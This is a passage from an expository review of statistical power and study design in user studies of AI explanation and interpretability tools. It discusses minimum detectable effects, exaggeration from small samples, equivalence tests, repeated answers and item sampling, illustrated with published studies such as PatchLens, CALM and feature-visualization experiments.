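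Lower demand can be good or bad in a learning tool. PatchLens leaves out most of the field's vocabulary, which makes a session easier partly because there is less to learn. In written comments, 45% of the Transformer Explainer group mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of the PatchLens group. About a third of the PatchLens group described trouble with the controls, compared with a tenth of the other group. These figures are rough because the two researchers who classified the comments often disagreed at first and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

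The PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly than the other group but rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 against 3.30 on a five-point scale (difference 0.16, interval −0.33 to 0.65). The interval is too wide to conclude that they were overconfident.

The clearest difference was in what people typed. Of the 32 participants who used PatchLens, 21 (66%) wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 (3%) who used Transformer Explainer. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is about 40 to 76 percentage points, so 61 people were more than enough to establish a difference of this size.

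This result may partly reflect how the tools and tutorial were designed. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and 9 of its 29 users ran no prompts. Of the 27 prompts that the others ran, 26 only added words to that default sentence. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that learners try one of their own. Many participants followed the tutorial's patterns closely. For instance, after an example about a favourite colour, one participant asked the model about a favourite kind of pet. The result shows that this combination of tool and tutorial gets people to experiment. It is still unclear whether experimenting helps them learn more, since the group that wrote more prompts did not do better on the test.

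### The earlier test of Transformer Explainer

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the tool of that name with two ordinary ways of learning the same material. They recruited on Prolific and paid participants $12. Applicants had to be interested in how text-generating AI works and rate their familiarity with generative AI at one of the lowest three of five levels. Thirty people used the tool, 30 read a blog post about GPT-2, and 30 watched a popular video series by 3Blue1Brown, an online maths educator. The team cut irrelevant parts of the blog post and videos so that all three groups could learn the same concepts in about 30 minutes.

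Participants then took a closed-book quiz with seven questions, for instance on why a model uses several "attention heads", components that relate the words of a text to one another. The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than the blog group and the video group (both p = 0.021). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would roughly double them to 0.04, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

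The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but they did worse on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can leave viewers with an illusion of understanding.

The screen asked applicants how familiar they felt with generative AI, so people with technical training could pass it. Of the 90 participants, 30% came from computer science or information technology. They may have been new to language models, but a seven-question quiz about a model's architecture is probably easier for them than for a nurse or a shop assistant.

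Cho and colleagues also removed far more people than the PatchLens team did. Of 128 initial participants, they excluded 38 (30%) for failing simple questions about the material, rushing through the quiz or spending five minutes or less on the material. Such checks are sensible on a site where some people click through tasks for money, but they happen after random assignment, and the questions about the material differed between groups. If the check for one group was harder to pass, it would have removed more of that group's weaker learners and raised its average score. In the PatchLens study, removing 6 of 67 people doubled the estimated difference. Comparing the groups with everyone included would show whether the 38 exclusions mattered.

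The two studies are compatible. Transformer Explainer did better than a blog post and a video on a quiz about how the model is built, and at least about as well as PatchLens on more general questions. How well a new tool does depends on what it is compared with. Transformer Explainer was less mentally demanding than the blog post in one study (p = 0.044) but more demanding than PatchLens in the other. In both studies, the researchers tested a tool they had built themselves. The knowledge result in the PatchLens study is somewhat more credible because it slightly favors Transformer Explainer over the researchers' own tool.

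### When every participant sees both versions

Before their main study, Cho and colleagues showed 145 people both an earlier version of the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. This was a within-subjects design, meaning each participant sees every condition. It suits questions about preference, since people can only compare things they have seen. It is less suited to testing knowledge, because participants still remember what they learned from the first resource when they start on the second.

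Researchers also use the design to test how well people read an explanation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a type of prediction model whose behaviour people can read from simple curves. In a model of bike rentals, for example, CALM has one curve for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off. An established alternative, the GA²M, shows the effect of the hour as a single curve plus heatmaps of how the hour combines with other features. CALM's developers expected people to find it harder to read one effect from several displays.

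Twenty-five unpaid participants, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning, took part online. Each answered four questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour, two using CALM's curves and two using the GA²M's curve and heatmaps. They answered correctly 54% of the time with CALM and 34% of the time with the GA²M (p < 0.05).

The main advantage of having every participant use both displays is precision. Some people read charts better than others, and in a between-subjects study these differences add noise. When everyone uses both displays, researchers can compare each person with themselves, which removes much of that noise. If people's scores with the two displays have a correlation of 0.5, then 25 people who use both give as precise a comparison as 100 people split into two groups, so a team that cannot pay participants can recruit far fewer of them.

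The main risk is that the first condition affects the second. Researchers usually guard against this by counterbalancing, or having half the participants start with each condition. In the CALM study, everyone started with CALM, after practising reading its curves on five warm-up questions about a simpler, artificial model. The GA²M came last, without a warm-up of this kind. Participants may have done worse with it because they were tired or less practised, rather than because heatmaps are harder to read. The order could also have helped the GA²M, since by then participants had already worked with the bike data. The paper lists the lack of counterbalancing as a caveat, but no analysis can separate the effect of the display from the effect of the order, because the order never varied.

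The percentages are also based on few answers. With 25 people and two questions, there were 50 answers for each display, and 27 were correct with CALM compared with 17 with the GA²M. Most of the difference comes from one question, which asked how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals. Ten people answered it correctly with CALM and three with the GA²M. On the other question, the counts were 17 and 14.

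Almost all of CALM's advantage came from the 13 of the 25 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert. The paper reports that this group answered 65.4% of questions correctly with CALM and 30.8% with the GA²M. With two questions each, that is 17 and 8 correct answers out of 26. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the other 12 participants with 10 correct answers out of 24 for CALM and 9 out of 24 for the GA²M. Twelve people are too few to conclude that CALM's curves do not help novices, but the study contains hardly any evidence that they do.

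## How large an effect can a few dozen participants reveal?

Whether 30 or 60 novices would have been enough to test CALM's curves depends on the size of the benefit. A few dozen people can be enough to reveal a large effect, but even a study with several hundred may miss a small one. Researchers can calculate the smallest effect their study is likely to detect before they recruit anyone.

### The smallest effect a design can reliably detect

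In the invented film-review study, with 15 people per group, the standard error of the difference was 4.4 percentage points. At the usual significance level, a difference is significant when it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 8.6 points. If the colours truly raised scores by exactly that threshold amount, half of the observed differences over many repetitions of the study would be above it, so the power would be 50%.

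For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the significance threshold of 1.96 plus 0.84, because 80% of values in a normal distribution are higher than the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives the same figure.

For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of individual scores times √(2/n). Dividing by the standard deviation converts it to the scale of the effect size d, so the minimum detectable effect is

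d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

| People per group | People in total | Minimum detectable d | On the film-review test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 1.02 | 12.3 points |
| 30 | 60 | 0.72 | 8.7 points |
| 64 | 128 | 0.50 | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 200 | 0.40 | 4.8 points |
| 390 | 780 | 0.20 | 2.4 points |

With 15 people per group, researchers can reliably detect only effects of a full standard deviation or more. An effect of one standard deviation would put the average person in the colour group ahead of 84% of the plain-text group. The observed difference in the invented study was half that size (d = 0.5). If that were the true effect, only about one in four studies of this size would find a significant difference.

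The formula is slightly too optimistic for the smallest groups because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few people. An exact calculation gives 1.06 for 15 people per group. The square root in the formula matters much more than this correction, because it means that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants.

Most of the user studies that Zhang and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 participants. Even a study with 100 people, split evenly between two conditions, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Splitting the same 100 people among three or four conditions makes each group smaller and raises that minimum.

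If every participant uses both versions, the limit also depends on r, the correlation between people's scores with one version and their scores with the other:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2(1 − r)/n)

Here n is the total number of participants. With 30 people and a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable effect is 0.51, compared with 1.02 if the same 30 people were split into two groups. With a correlation of 0.8, the minimum falls to 0.32. Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, so they should calculate this minimum for several plausible values.

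### Preferences and other yes-or-no results

Suppose 30 people try two explanation systems and 21 of them (70%) prefer the new one. A 95% confidence interval for the share in the population runs from about 52% to 83%. (This is Wilson's interval, which is more accurate in small samples than the textbook formula.) 21 is the smallest majority of 30 that is statistically significant, but the true share could still be barely more than half. In a sample of 145 people, 74% preferred Transformer Explainer to a blog post, which gives a narrower interval of about 66% to 80%.

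Comparing the shares in two separate groups takes more people. With 30 people per group, a study has 80% power only if the true shares differ by at least about 35 percentage points, for example 32% in one group and 68% in the other. Some effects are that large, such as the difference between the shares of PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users who wrote a prompt from scratch.

### What the PatchLens study could have detected

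Readers can calculate the precision of the PatchLens knowledge test from its main result, a difference of −1.22 questions with an interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The interval extends 1.56 questions on either side of the estimate, which is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.78. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable difference of about 2.2 questions, which matches the 2.20 that Lincroft and colleagues report.

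With groups of 32 and 29, a standard error of 0.78 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3.04 questions. The detectable difference is therefore d = 0.72, the same as in the table for 30 per group, and the observed difference is d = 0.40. If 1.22 questions were the true difference, a study with 80% power would need

n = 2 × (2.8 × 3.04 / 1.22)² ≈ 98 people per group

or 196 in total instead of 61. But the true difference may well be smaller than the observed one. If it were half as large, the study would need about 390 people per group. A team planning a follow-up would do better to decide how many questions' difference would matter to a teacher, and to calculate the sample size from that.

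Lincroft and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect but not the "post-hoc power", the power to detect the difference they had just observed. This was sensible, because post-hoc power only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a post-hoc power of about 50%, and a higher p-value corresponds to less. Gelman and Carlin add that researchers often use post-hoc power to explain away a non-significant finding. The minimum detectable effect does not have this problem, because it depends on the number of participants and the spread of their scores rather than on the observed difference between the groups.

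### Which effects are realistic?

A power calculation requires an assumption about the true effect. According to Gelman and Carlin, researchers usually take an estimate from an earlier study or assume the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and both methods tend to produce studies that are too small. Promising pilot results are often partly due to luck. A team that took d = 0.5 from the invented study would recruit 64 people per group and expect 80% power, but if the true effect were 0.2, the power would be about 20%.

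Planning a study around the smallest effect that matters seems easier to defend than Gelman and Carlin suggest. If nobody would act on a smaller effect, missing it does little harm. The researchers have to accept that a non-significant result is likely and that it will not show that the effect is zero.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better guide to how large an effect is realistic. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people made decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, and different participants received different kinds of help. The outcome was the share of correct decisions.

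| AI advice with explanations compared with | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | about 58 |
| AI advice without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | about 1,940 |

The pooled effects are on the same scale as d, slightly corrected for small samples. The last column applies the two-group formula to each one. Fewer than 120 people are enough to show that AI advice with explanations beats no help, but most of that benefit seems to come from the advice. To detect the effect of adding explanations, which is 0.09, researchers would need nearly 3,900 people. On the film-review test, an effect of that size would be a gain of about one percentage point.

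Haag's data contain 68 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, averaging about 113 participants each. Even with two equal groups, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only effects of 0.53 or more, about six times the pooled effect. Most of these studies therefore had little chance of detecting an average-sized benefit on their own.

The estimate of 0.09 is an average over different tasks and explanations. Haag measures the variation between studies using I², the percentage of variation in results that sampling error does not explain. I² is 86% for the comparison with no support, so the benefit of AI help clearly varies between settings. It is 50% for the comparison with AI advice alone, but removing five unusual results reduces it to 15% and barely changes the pooled effect, which becomes 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16). So a few settings account for most of this variation,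 and the effect of explanations seems to be consistently small in the others.

Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a checklist from medical research and found a low risk in 17 studies, some concerns in 12 and a high risk in 4. Typical problems were excluding participants after random assignment and leaving out information about the assignment itself. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

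Weak methods that inflate results could explain this pattern, but only four studies had a high risk of bias. In the comparison with no support, but not in this one, the benefit was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62 against 0.37), although that difference could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that the better studies give no reason to expect an average benefit much above 0.1.

Other uses of explanations may have larger effects. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output and studies that showed explanations only after a decision, to help people with later decisions. The meta-analysis also doesn't cover tests of knowledge like the one in the PatchLens study. A team testing whether a tool teaches people how language models work should not assume an effect of 0.09, but it has no comparable pooled estimate to use instead.

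### When a small study does reach significance

A significant result from a small study can exaggerate the true effect, so reaching significance despite the small sample doesn't make the result especially convincing. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dialogue systems, A and B. Suppose that 65% of people prefer B. A study of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, and a study of 25 has about 30%. In the smaller study, at least 18 of the 25 participants (72%) have to prefer B for the result to be significant, so every study of that size that correctly finds a significant preference for B will exaggerate it.

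Gelman and Carlin describe this problem with two quantities. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both depend on the true effect and the standard error.

If the true effect is d = 0.2 and each group has 30 people, the standard error is √(2/30) = 0.258. An estimate then has to be at least 1.96 × 0.258 = 0.51 to be significant, which is two and a half times the true effect. If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 118 would find a significant benefit, 3 would find significant harm, and 879 would find nothing significant, so the power is about 12%. The significant estimates would have an average size of 0.63, which is 3.2 times the true effect.

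The same calculation for other true effects, always with 30 people per group, gives the following results.

| True d | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 6% | 16% | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 3% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 49% | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 87% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |

If explanations improve decisions by 0.09, as in Haag's pooled estimate, a significant result from a study with a few dozen participants would overstate the benefit about sevenfold on average. About one significant result in six would wrongly suggest that explanations do harm. Small studies are much more reliable when effects are large. Gelman and Carlin note that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and results in the wrong direction become a problem when it is below about 10%.

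Even a study of thousands of people can produce misleading significant results when the true effect is small. Gelman and Carlin examine a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well below one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

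The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If the researchers used their own significant estimate, its exaggeration would carry into the calculation and make the study look far more powerful than it was. The pooled effect of 0.09 is a reasonable choice for decisions with AI advice, provided the researchers also try smaller and larger values.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help little with designing studies or interpreting results, but can be valuable for teaching and for discussing studies that did not follow good research practices. It recommends instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant, or correcting the estimate for bias. In place of the sign error, it recommends testing whether the effect exceeds a stated minimum. Gelman (2016),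 in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use the calculations himself, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original paper recommends such calculations before and after data collection.

The critical effect size is probably the most practical of these tools for a reader of a small user study, because it requires no guess about the true effect. With 30 people per group, it is about 0.5. If an effect that large seems implausible for the explanation being tested, a significant result is probably an overestimate.

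The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance. If all 1,000 teams reported their estimates, including the 879 that were not significant, the average would be close to the true 0.2. A small study is imprecise, but it is not biased towards large effects if it reports its estimate and interval regardless of the outcome.

### Several outcomes and selective publication

User studies often measure understanding, accuracy, trust, satisfaction and mental effort, and each measure adds another chance of a significant result. If an explanation system has no effect on any of five independent outcomes, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If it has a true effect of 0.2 on each outcome and there are 30 people per group, that probability is about 47%, even though each test has only 12% power. The reported effect would usually be about three times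 too large. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which makes the 23% and 47% figures somewhat lower.

Researchers can limit false positives from multiple tests by naming one main outcome in advance or by using a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. In the PatchLens study, mental demand was one of four ratings of participants' experience. Its p-value of 0.009 is below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, so the result remains significant after correcting for the four ratings. It might not if the correction also covered every other outcome in the study.

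Selective publication also exaggerates effects across a whole field. Suppose 100 teams test explanations with a true effect of 0.2, using 30 people per group, and journals accept only the significant results. About 12 papers would appear, with estimates averaging about 0.6, and a meta-analysis of those papers would reproduce the exaggeration. A team that used 0.6 to plan a new study would recruit about 44 people per group, when it needs about 390 to detect the true effect reliably.

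Haag checked for publication bias with Egger's test, which examines whether less precise studies report larger effects, and found no sign of it. Many of the pooled results were close to zero, so researchers do publish disappointing findings. But the pooled effect is so small that even moderate publication bias would matter. For the comparison with AI advice alone, the test's interval for the bias runs from −0.54 to 1.07 standard errors. In a study with 57 people per group, a bias of one standard error would inflate the estimate by about 0.19, twice the pooled effect.

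### Low power in language-technology experiments

Researchers who build explanations for text models often come from natural language processing (NLP), which had a problem with statistical power before language models became widely used. In 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading NLP conference, Card and colleagues found 117 comparisons in which people rated the output of a new model and of the best existing one. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Many papers left out basic details. For example, they did not report the number of raters for 28% of the experiments.

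These experiments involve many people rating many items, so the formula for two groups does not apply, and Card and colleagues used simulation instead. They assumed a true difference between two models and generated artificial data sets of ratings, in which raters varied in generosity and items varied in quality. They then ran a significance test on each data set and took the share of significant results as the power.

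Card and colleagues concluded that many human evaluations in NLP were underpowered. The most common design used three raters and 100 items. With the variation typical of most of the real data sets they examined, this design had less than 80% power unless the difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 points, a large improvement over the best existing model. Even with unusually little variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required 10 or more ratings for each of 100 items.

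These results describe papers from 2019 and ratings of text, so they do not measure the power of today's studies of explanations. They do show that a common design can have too little power to detect the effects researchers are looking for. Simulation is also useful for studies of explanations because it can account for differences between test items, which the two-group formula ignores.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

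With 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.2, 88% of studies will find no significant difference. If the explanation had no effect, 95% would, so finding no significant difference is only weak evidence against a small benefit. It is much stronger evidence against a large benefit, because only 13% of studies would find no significant difference if the true effect were 0.8.

In the meta-analyses of explanations, the conclusion changed while the evidence stayed much the same. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of AI predictions alone. Haag describes its estimate as small, positive and not significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of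 the 2026 analysis, pooled 14 papers and found an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. It concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. The 2026 analysis has 27 articles and the estimate is still 0.09, but the interval is now 0.01 to 0.16 and the effect is significant. Reading the 2024 result as "no effect" and the 2026 result as "an effect" would suggest a reversal, although the estimate is the same.

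*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI predictions, predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions, and the paper concludes that explanations did not specifically improve them further. This result rules out a useful benefit from explanations only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups with predictions is too small to matter.

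To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. It combines two significance tests, one of whether the true difference is above the lower limit of the margin they chose in advance as negligible, and one of whether it is below the upper limit. With the usual threshold of 0.05 for each, both are significant when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (Requiring the 95% interval to lie inside is stricter.)

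Choosing the margin is the hard part because it requires a judgement about how large an effect matters, not a statistical calculation. One extra correct answer in every hundred may be worth having for a medical decision, but may be worthless if the tool takes users several minutes per decision. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can almost always find one that gives the answer they want.

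Equivalence tests also need large samples. If the true difference is zero and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing equivalence, each group needs about 17/m² people, where m is the equivalence margin in standard deviations.

| Margin | People per group |
|---|---|
| ±0.5 | about 70 |
| ±0.33 (one question on the PatchLens test) | about 160 |
| ±0.2 | about 430 |

With 30 people per group, the margin would have to be about ±0.76. Few researchers would accept this on the film-review test, where it would mean treating a difference of 9 percentage points as negligible. A small study can therefore rarely show that an explanation makes no difference, even when that is true.

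If an explanation is expensive to produce, its developers may only want to know whether the benefit could be large enough to justify the cost. They can judge this from the upper end of the interval. Hase and Bansal's interval for LIME on film reviews extended to a gain of 10.6 points, so a worthwhile benefit remained possible. The interval in Haag's 2026 analysis ends at 0.16. Someone who had decided in advance that an average benefit below 0.2 was not worth having could conclude that the average benefit of explanations in decisions of this kind is too small, even though it is statistically significant.

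## Do more questions per participant make up for fewer participants?

A team that can recruit only 30 people may try to compensate by asking each of them more questions. This does make the study more precise, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If 30 people answer 40 questions each, the 1,200 answers will usually give a much less precise result than one answer each from 1,200 people.

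### What repeated answers add

In a test of the film-review classifier, a careful reader will do better than average on most reviews, and someone who misunderstood the instructions will do worse on most of them. After a few dozen answers from one participant, the researchers know fairly well how good that person is at the task. They learn little about how good people in general are by collecting more answers from the same participant.

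The correlation r between two answers from one person measures this resemblance. If n people answer k questions each, their answers are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = nk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 30 people each answer 40 questions, and the correlation between answers from the same person (r) is 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 245 independent answers. An analysis that treated all 1,200 answers as independent would give a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

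The formula follows from the variance (the squared standard deviation) of one person's average score, which is proportional to r + (1 − r)/k. Asking more questions shrinks the second term but not the first, which reflects lasting differences between people. The effective number therefore cannot exceed n/r, which is 300 in this example.

| Questions for each of 30 people | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
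|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 254 | 158 | 81 |
| 40 | 674 | 245 | 94 |
| 200 | 1,205 | 287 | 99 |
| Upper limit | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |

The PatchLens results give a rough estimate of r for a knowledge test. If each participant's 13 answers had been independent, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.7 questions. The standard deviation was about 3.0, which implies that r was about 0.17. The 793 answers from 61 people therefore gave about as much information as 260 independent answers. Doubling the length of the test would have reduced the standard error by about 7%, while doubling the number of participants would have reduced it by 29%.

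Long sessions can still make sense, because each new participant takes time to recruit and instruct. But suppose this overhead takes as long as answering 10 questions, and r is 0.1. Then 75 people could answer 10 questions each in the same total time as 30 people answering 40 each. The larger group would give 750 answers and the smaller group 1,200, but the 750 would provide as much information as about 395 independent answers, compared with about 245 for the 1,200.

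The calculations for the invented film-review study already took this into account, because they used one score per participant. Researchers make the mistake when they analyze each answer as if it came from a different person.

### When each participant sees every condition

The formula for the effective number applies to between-subjects comparisons. In a within-subjects design, such as the CALM study, differences in skill between people cancel out.

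Suppose 30 people answer 40 questions each, with r = 0.1 and about 65% correct answers. If half see colours and half see plain text, the standard error of the difference is about 6.1 percentage points. If everyone answers 20 questions with colours and 20 without, and the colours help everyone equally, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and more questions would keep reducing it.

Explanations probably help some people more than others. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error in the within-subjects design rises to about 3.2 points, and adding questions cannot bring it below 1.8 points. This limit depends on how much the benefit varies between people, not on how much they differ in skill.

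### Test items are a sample too

The questions in a study are also a sample, usually a small one. Researchers who test coloured words on 20 film reviews want to know whether the colours help with film reviews in general, but 20 other reviews might have given a different result, even with the same participants. For instance, most of CALM's advantage over the GA²M came from one of only two questions.

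The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about research on language in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers compared how people respond to different kinds of words, using a short list of each kind. Their significance tests allowed for the possibility that other participants would respond differently, but not that other words would give different results, so strictly their conclusions applied only to the words on the lists. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise to a language must treat the words they test as a random sample, just as they treat participants.

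With a fixed number of test items, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100% (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014, *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*).

Suppose coloured words raise accuracy by 6 points on average across all film reviews, but the benefit varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 15 points. Colours may help a lot with a review that contains one decisive word, but mislead readers of an ironic one. The average benefit in a random set of 20 reviews then has a standard error of at least 15 / √20, or about 3.4 points, however many people take part. The study's power to detect the benefit would be at most about 40%. With 60 reviews, the maximum would be about 86%.

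Ignoring the sampling of items can also produce false positives. Even if colours made no difference on average across all reviews, they would slightly help or hurt in almost any particular set of 20. With a million participants, an analysis that ignored the sampling would give a significant result nearly every time.

Researchers can account for both samples with a mixed-effects model. It describes each answer as the sum of several parts:

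- the overall accuracy and the average effect of the explanation
- how much better or worse this person does than others, and how much more or less the explanation helps them
- how much easier or harder this item is than others, and how much more or less the explanation helps with it
- chance

The model treats the effects of individual people and items as random draws, called random effects, and estimates how widely they vary. If the benefit differs a lot between items and the study has few items, the model gives a wide interval for the average effect, however many people took part.

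A handful of items provides little data for estimating how much items vary. The statistical model also treats the items as a random sample of those the researchers care about, which is not true of items they picked because the explanations looked good. Most user studies also explain only one AI model, so no statistical method can show how much the result would vary between AI models.

### How Hase and Bansal handled repeated answers

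Hase and Bansal collected many responses from few participants, and their analysis accounted for variation among both participants and items. They tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, film reviews and tables of personal data, for a total of ten conditions. Of the 32 undergraduates, they excluded two for failing a screening test and one for finishing extremely fast. Ten of the remaining 29 returned for a second session with a new method and new data. The 39 sessions produced 2,166 responses, about 56 per session.

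The study used two tasks. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. In both tasks, each participant's predictions without explanations were the baseline for their predictions with explanations.

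Hase and Bansal calculated confidence intervals with a block bootstrap. This method randomly resamples the participants and the test items, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the result for the new sample, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on who took part and which items they saw.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output for film reviews 62.7% of the time, based on 1,144 responses. If these responses had been independent, the 95% interval would extend 2.8 points on either side. Hase and Bansal report a much wider interval of 7.1 points on either side, about what 180 independent responses would give.

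The two statistically significant results were the gain from LIME with tables (p = 0.014) and a 9.5-point gain in counterfactual simulation from Prototype, an example-based method (95% interval 1.0 to 18.1, p = 0.032). In forward simulation, accuracy with Prototype fell by 2.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A combination of LIME and three other methods produced no clear gain in either task.

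The evidence for the two gains is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Hase and Bansal tested each method on two kinds of data and in two tasks, which makes 20 comparisons. About one of these would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect, and neither result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. The LIME result is also based on only 179 responses, probably from only three or four people. A bootstrap cannot show what a wider range of people would have done, and with so few participants it tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

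Also, no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could have contributed to the gains. It probably contributed little, since accuracy barely changed with several of the other methods.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still uses this measure. It defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. The definition doesn't specify which people or inputs researchers should average over, so two studies can report the same measure even though their results generalise to very different people or inputs.

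### From ten people in a laboratory to 1,900 online

One line of research on networks that recognise images increased both its number of participants and its number of items over several years. These networks contain thousands of components called units, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. To show what a unit responds to, researchers often use feature visualizations, which are images that a computer creates by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. A simpler method is to show the real photographs that trigger the strongest responses.

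Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared natural images with feature visualization in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, 10 people familiar with neural networks like GoogLeNet came to a laboratory and judged 45 of its units under every condition. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without example images, their accuracy was close to chance. Ten people were enough to establish that participants like these do better with photographs, because everyone used both kinds of images and the difference was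 large.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 units. With the same display of 18 example images, photographs led by 91% to 72%. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = 0.44) and suggested that future studies might not need experts. But comparing average scores between groups of 10 and 13 people can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so experts may still have had a considerable advantage.

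The study also used more varied items than most. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so the result did not depend on a single set of pictures. For the first experiment, the researchers chose 36 units at random and hand-picked another nine that looked easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking matters little, but nine units are too few to be confident of that.

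Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, first repeated the comparison online. They used simulations to choose a sample size of 130 people for each kind of image, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Each person answered nine main questions. The 260 crowdworkers were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, so the main finding held with many more people and in a less controlled setting.

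The next task was harder. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. This tests whether people know which part of an image matters to the unit. Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions and judged 18 units, with 10 sets of images per unit. They were right 60% of the time without example images and 66% or 67% with every kind of example, including photographs and synthetic images.

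So the advantage of photographs did not carry over to the new task. Accuracy also differed more between units than between kinds of examples. It was clearly below chance for one unit, close to chance or slightly above it for most, and high for a few. A study using only two or three of these units could have concluded either that people understand units well or that they don't understand them at all.

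*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest study, used the original task again. It covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

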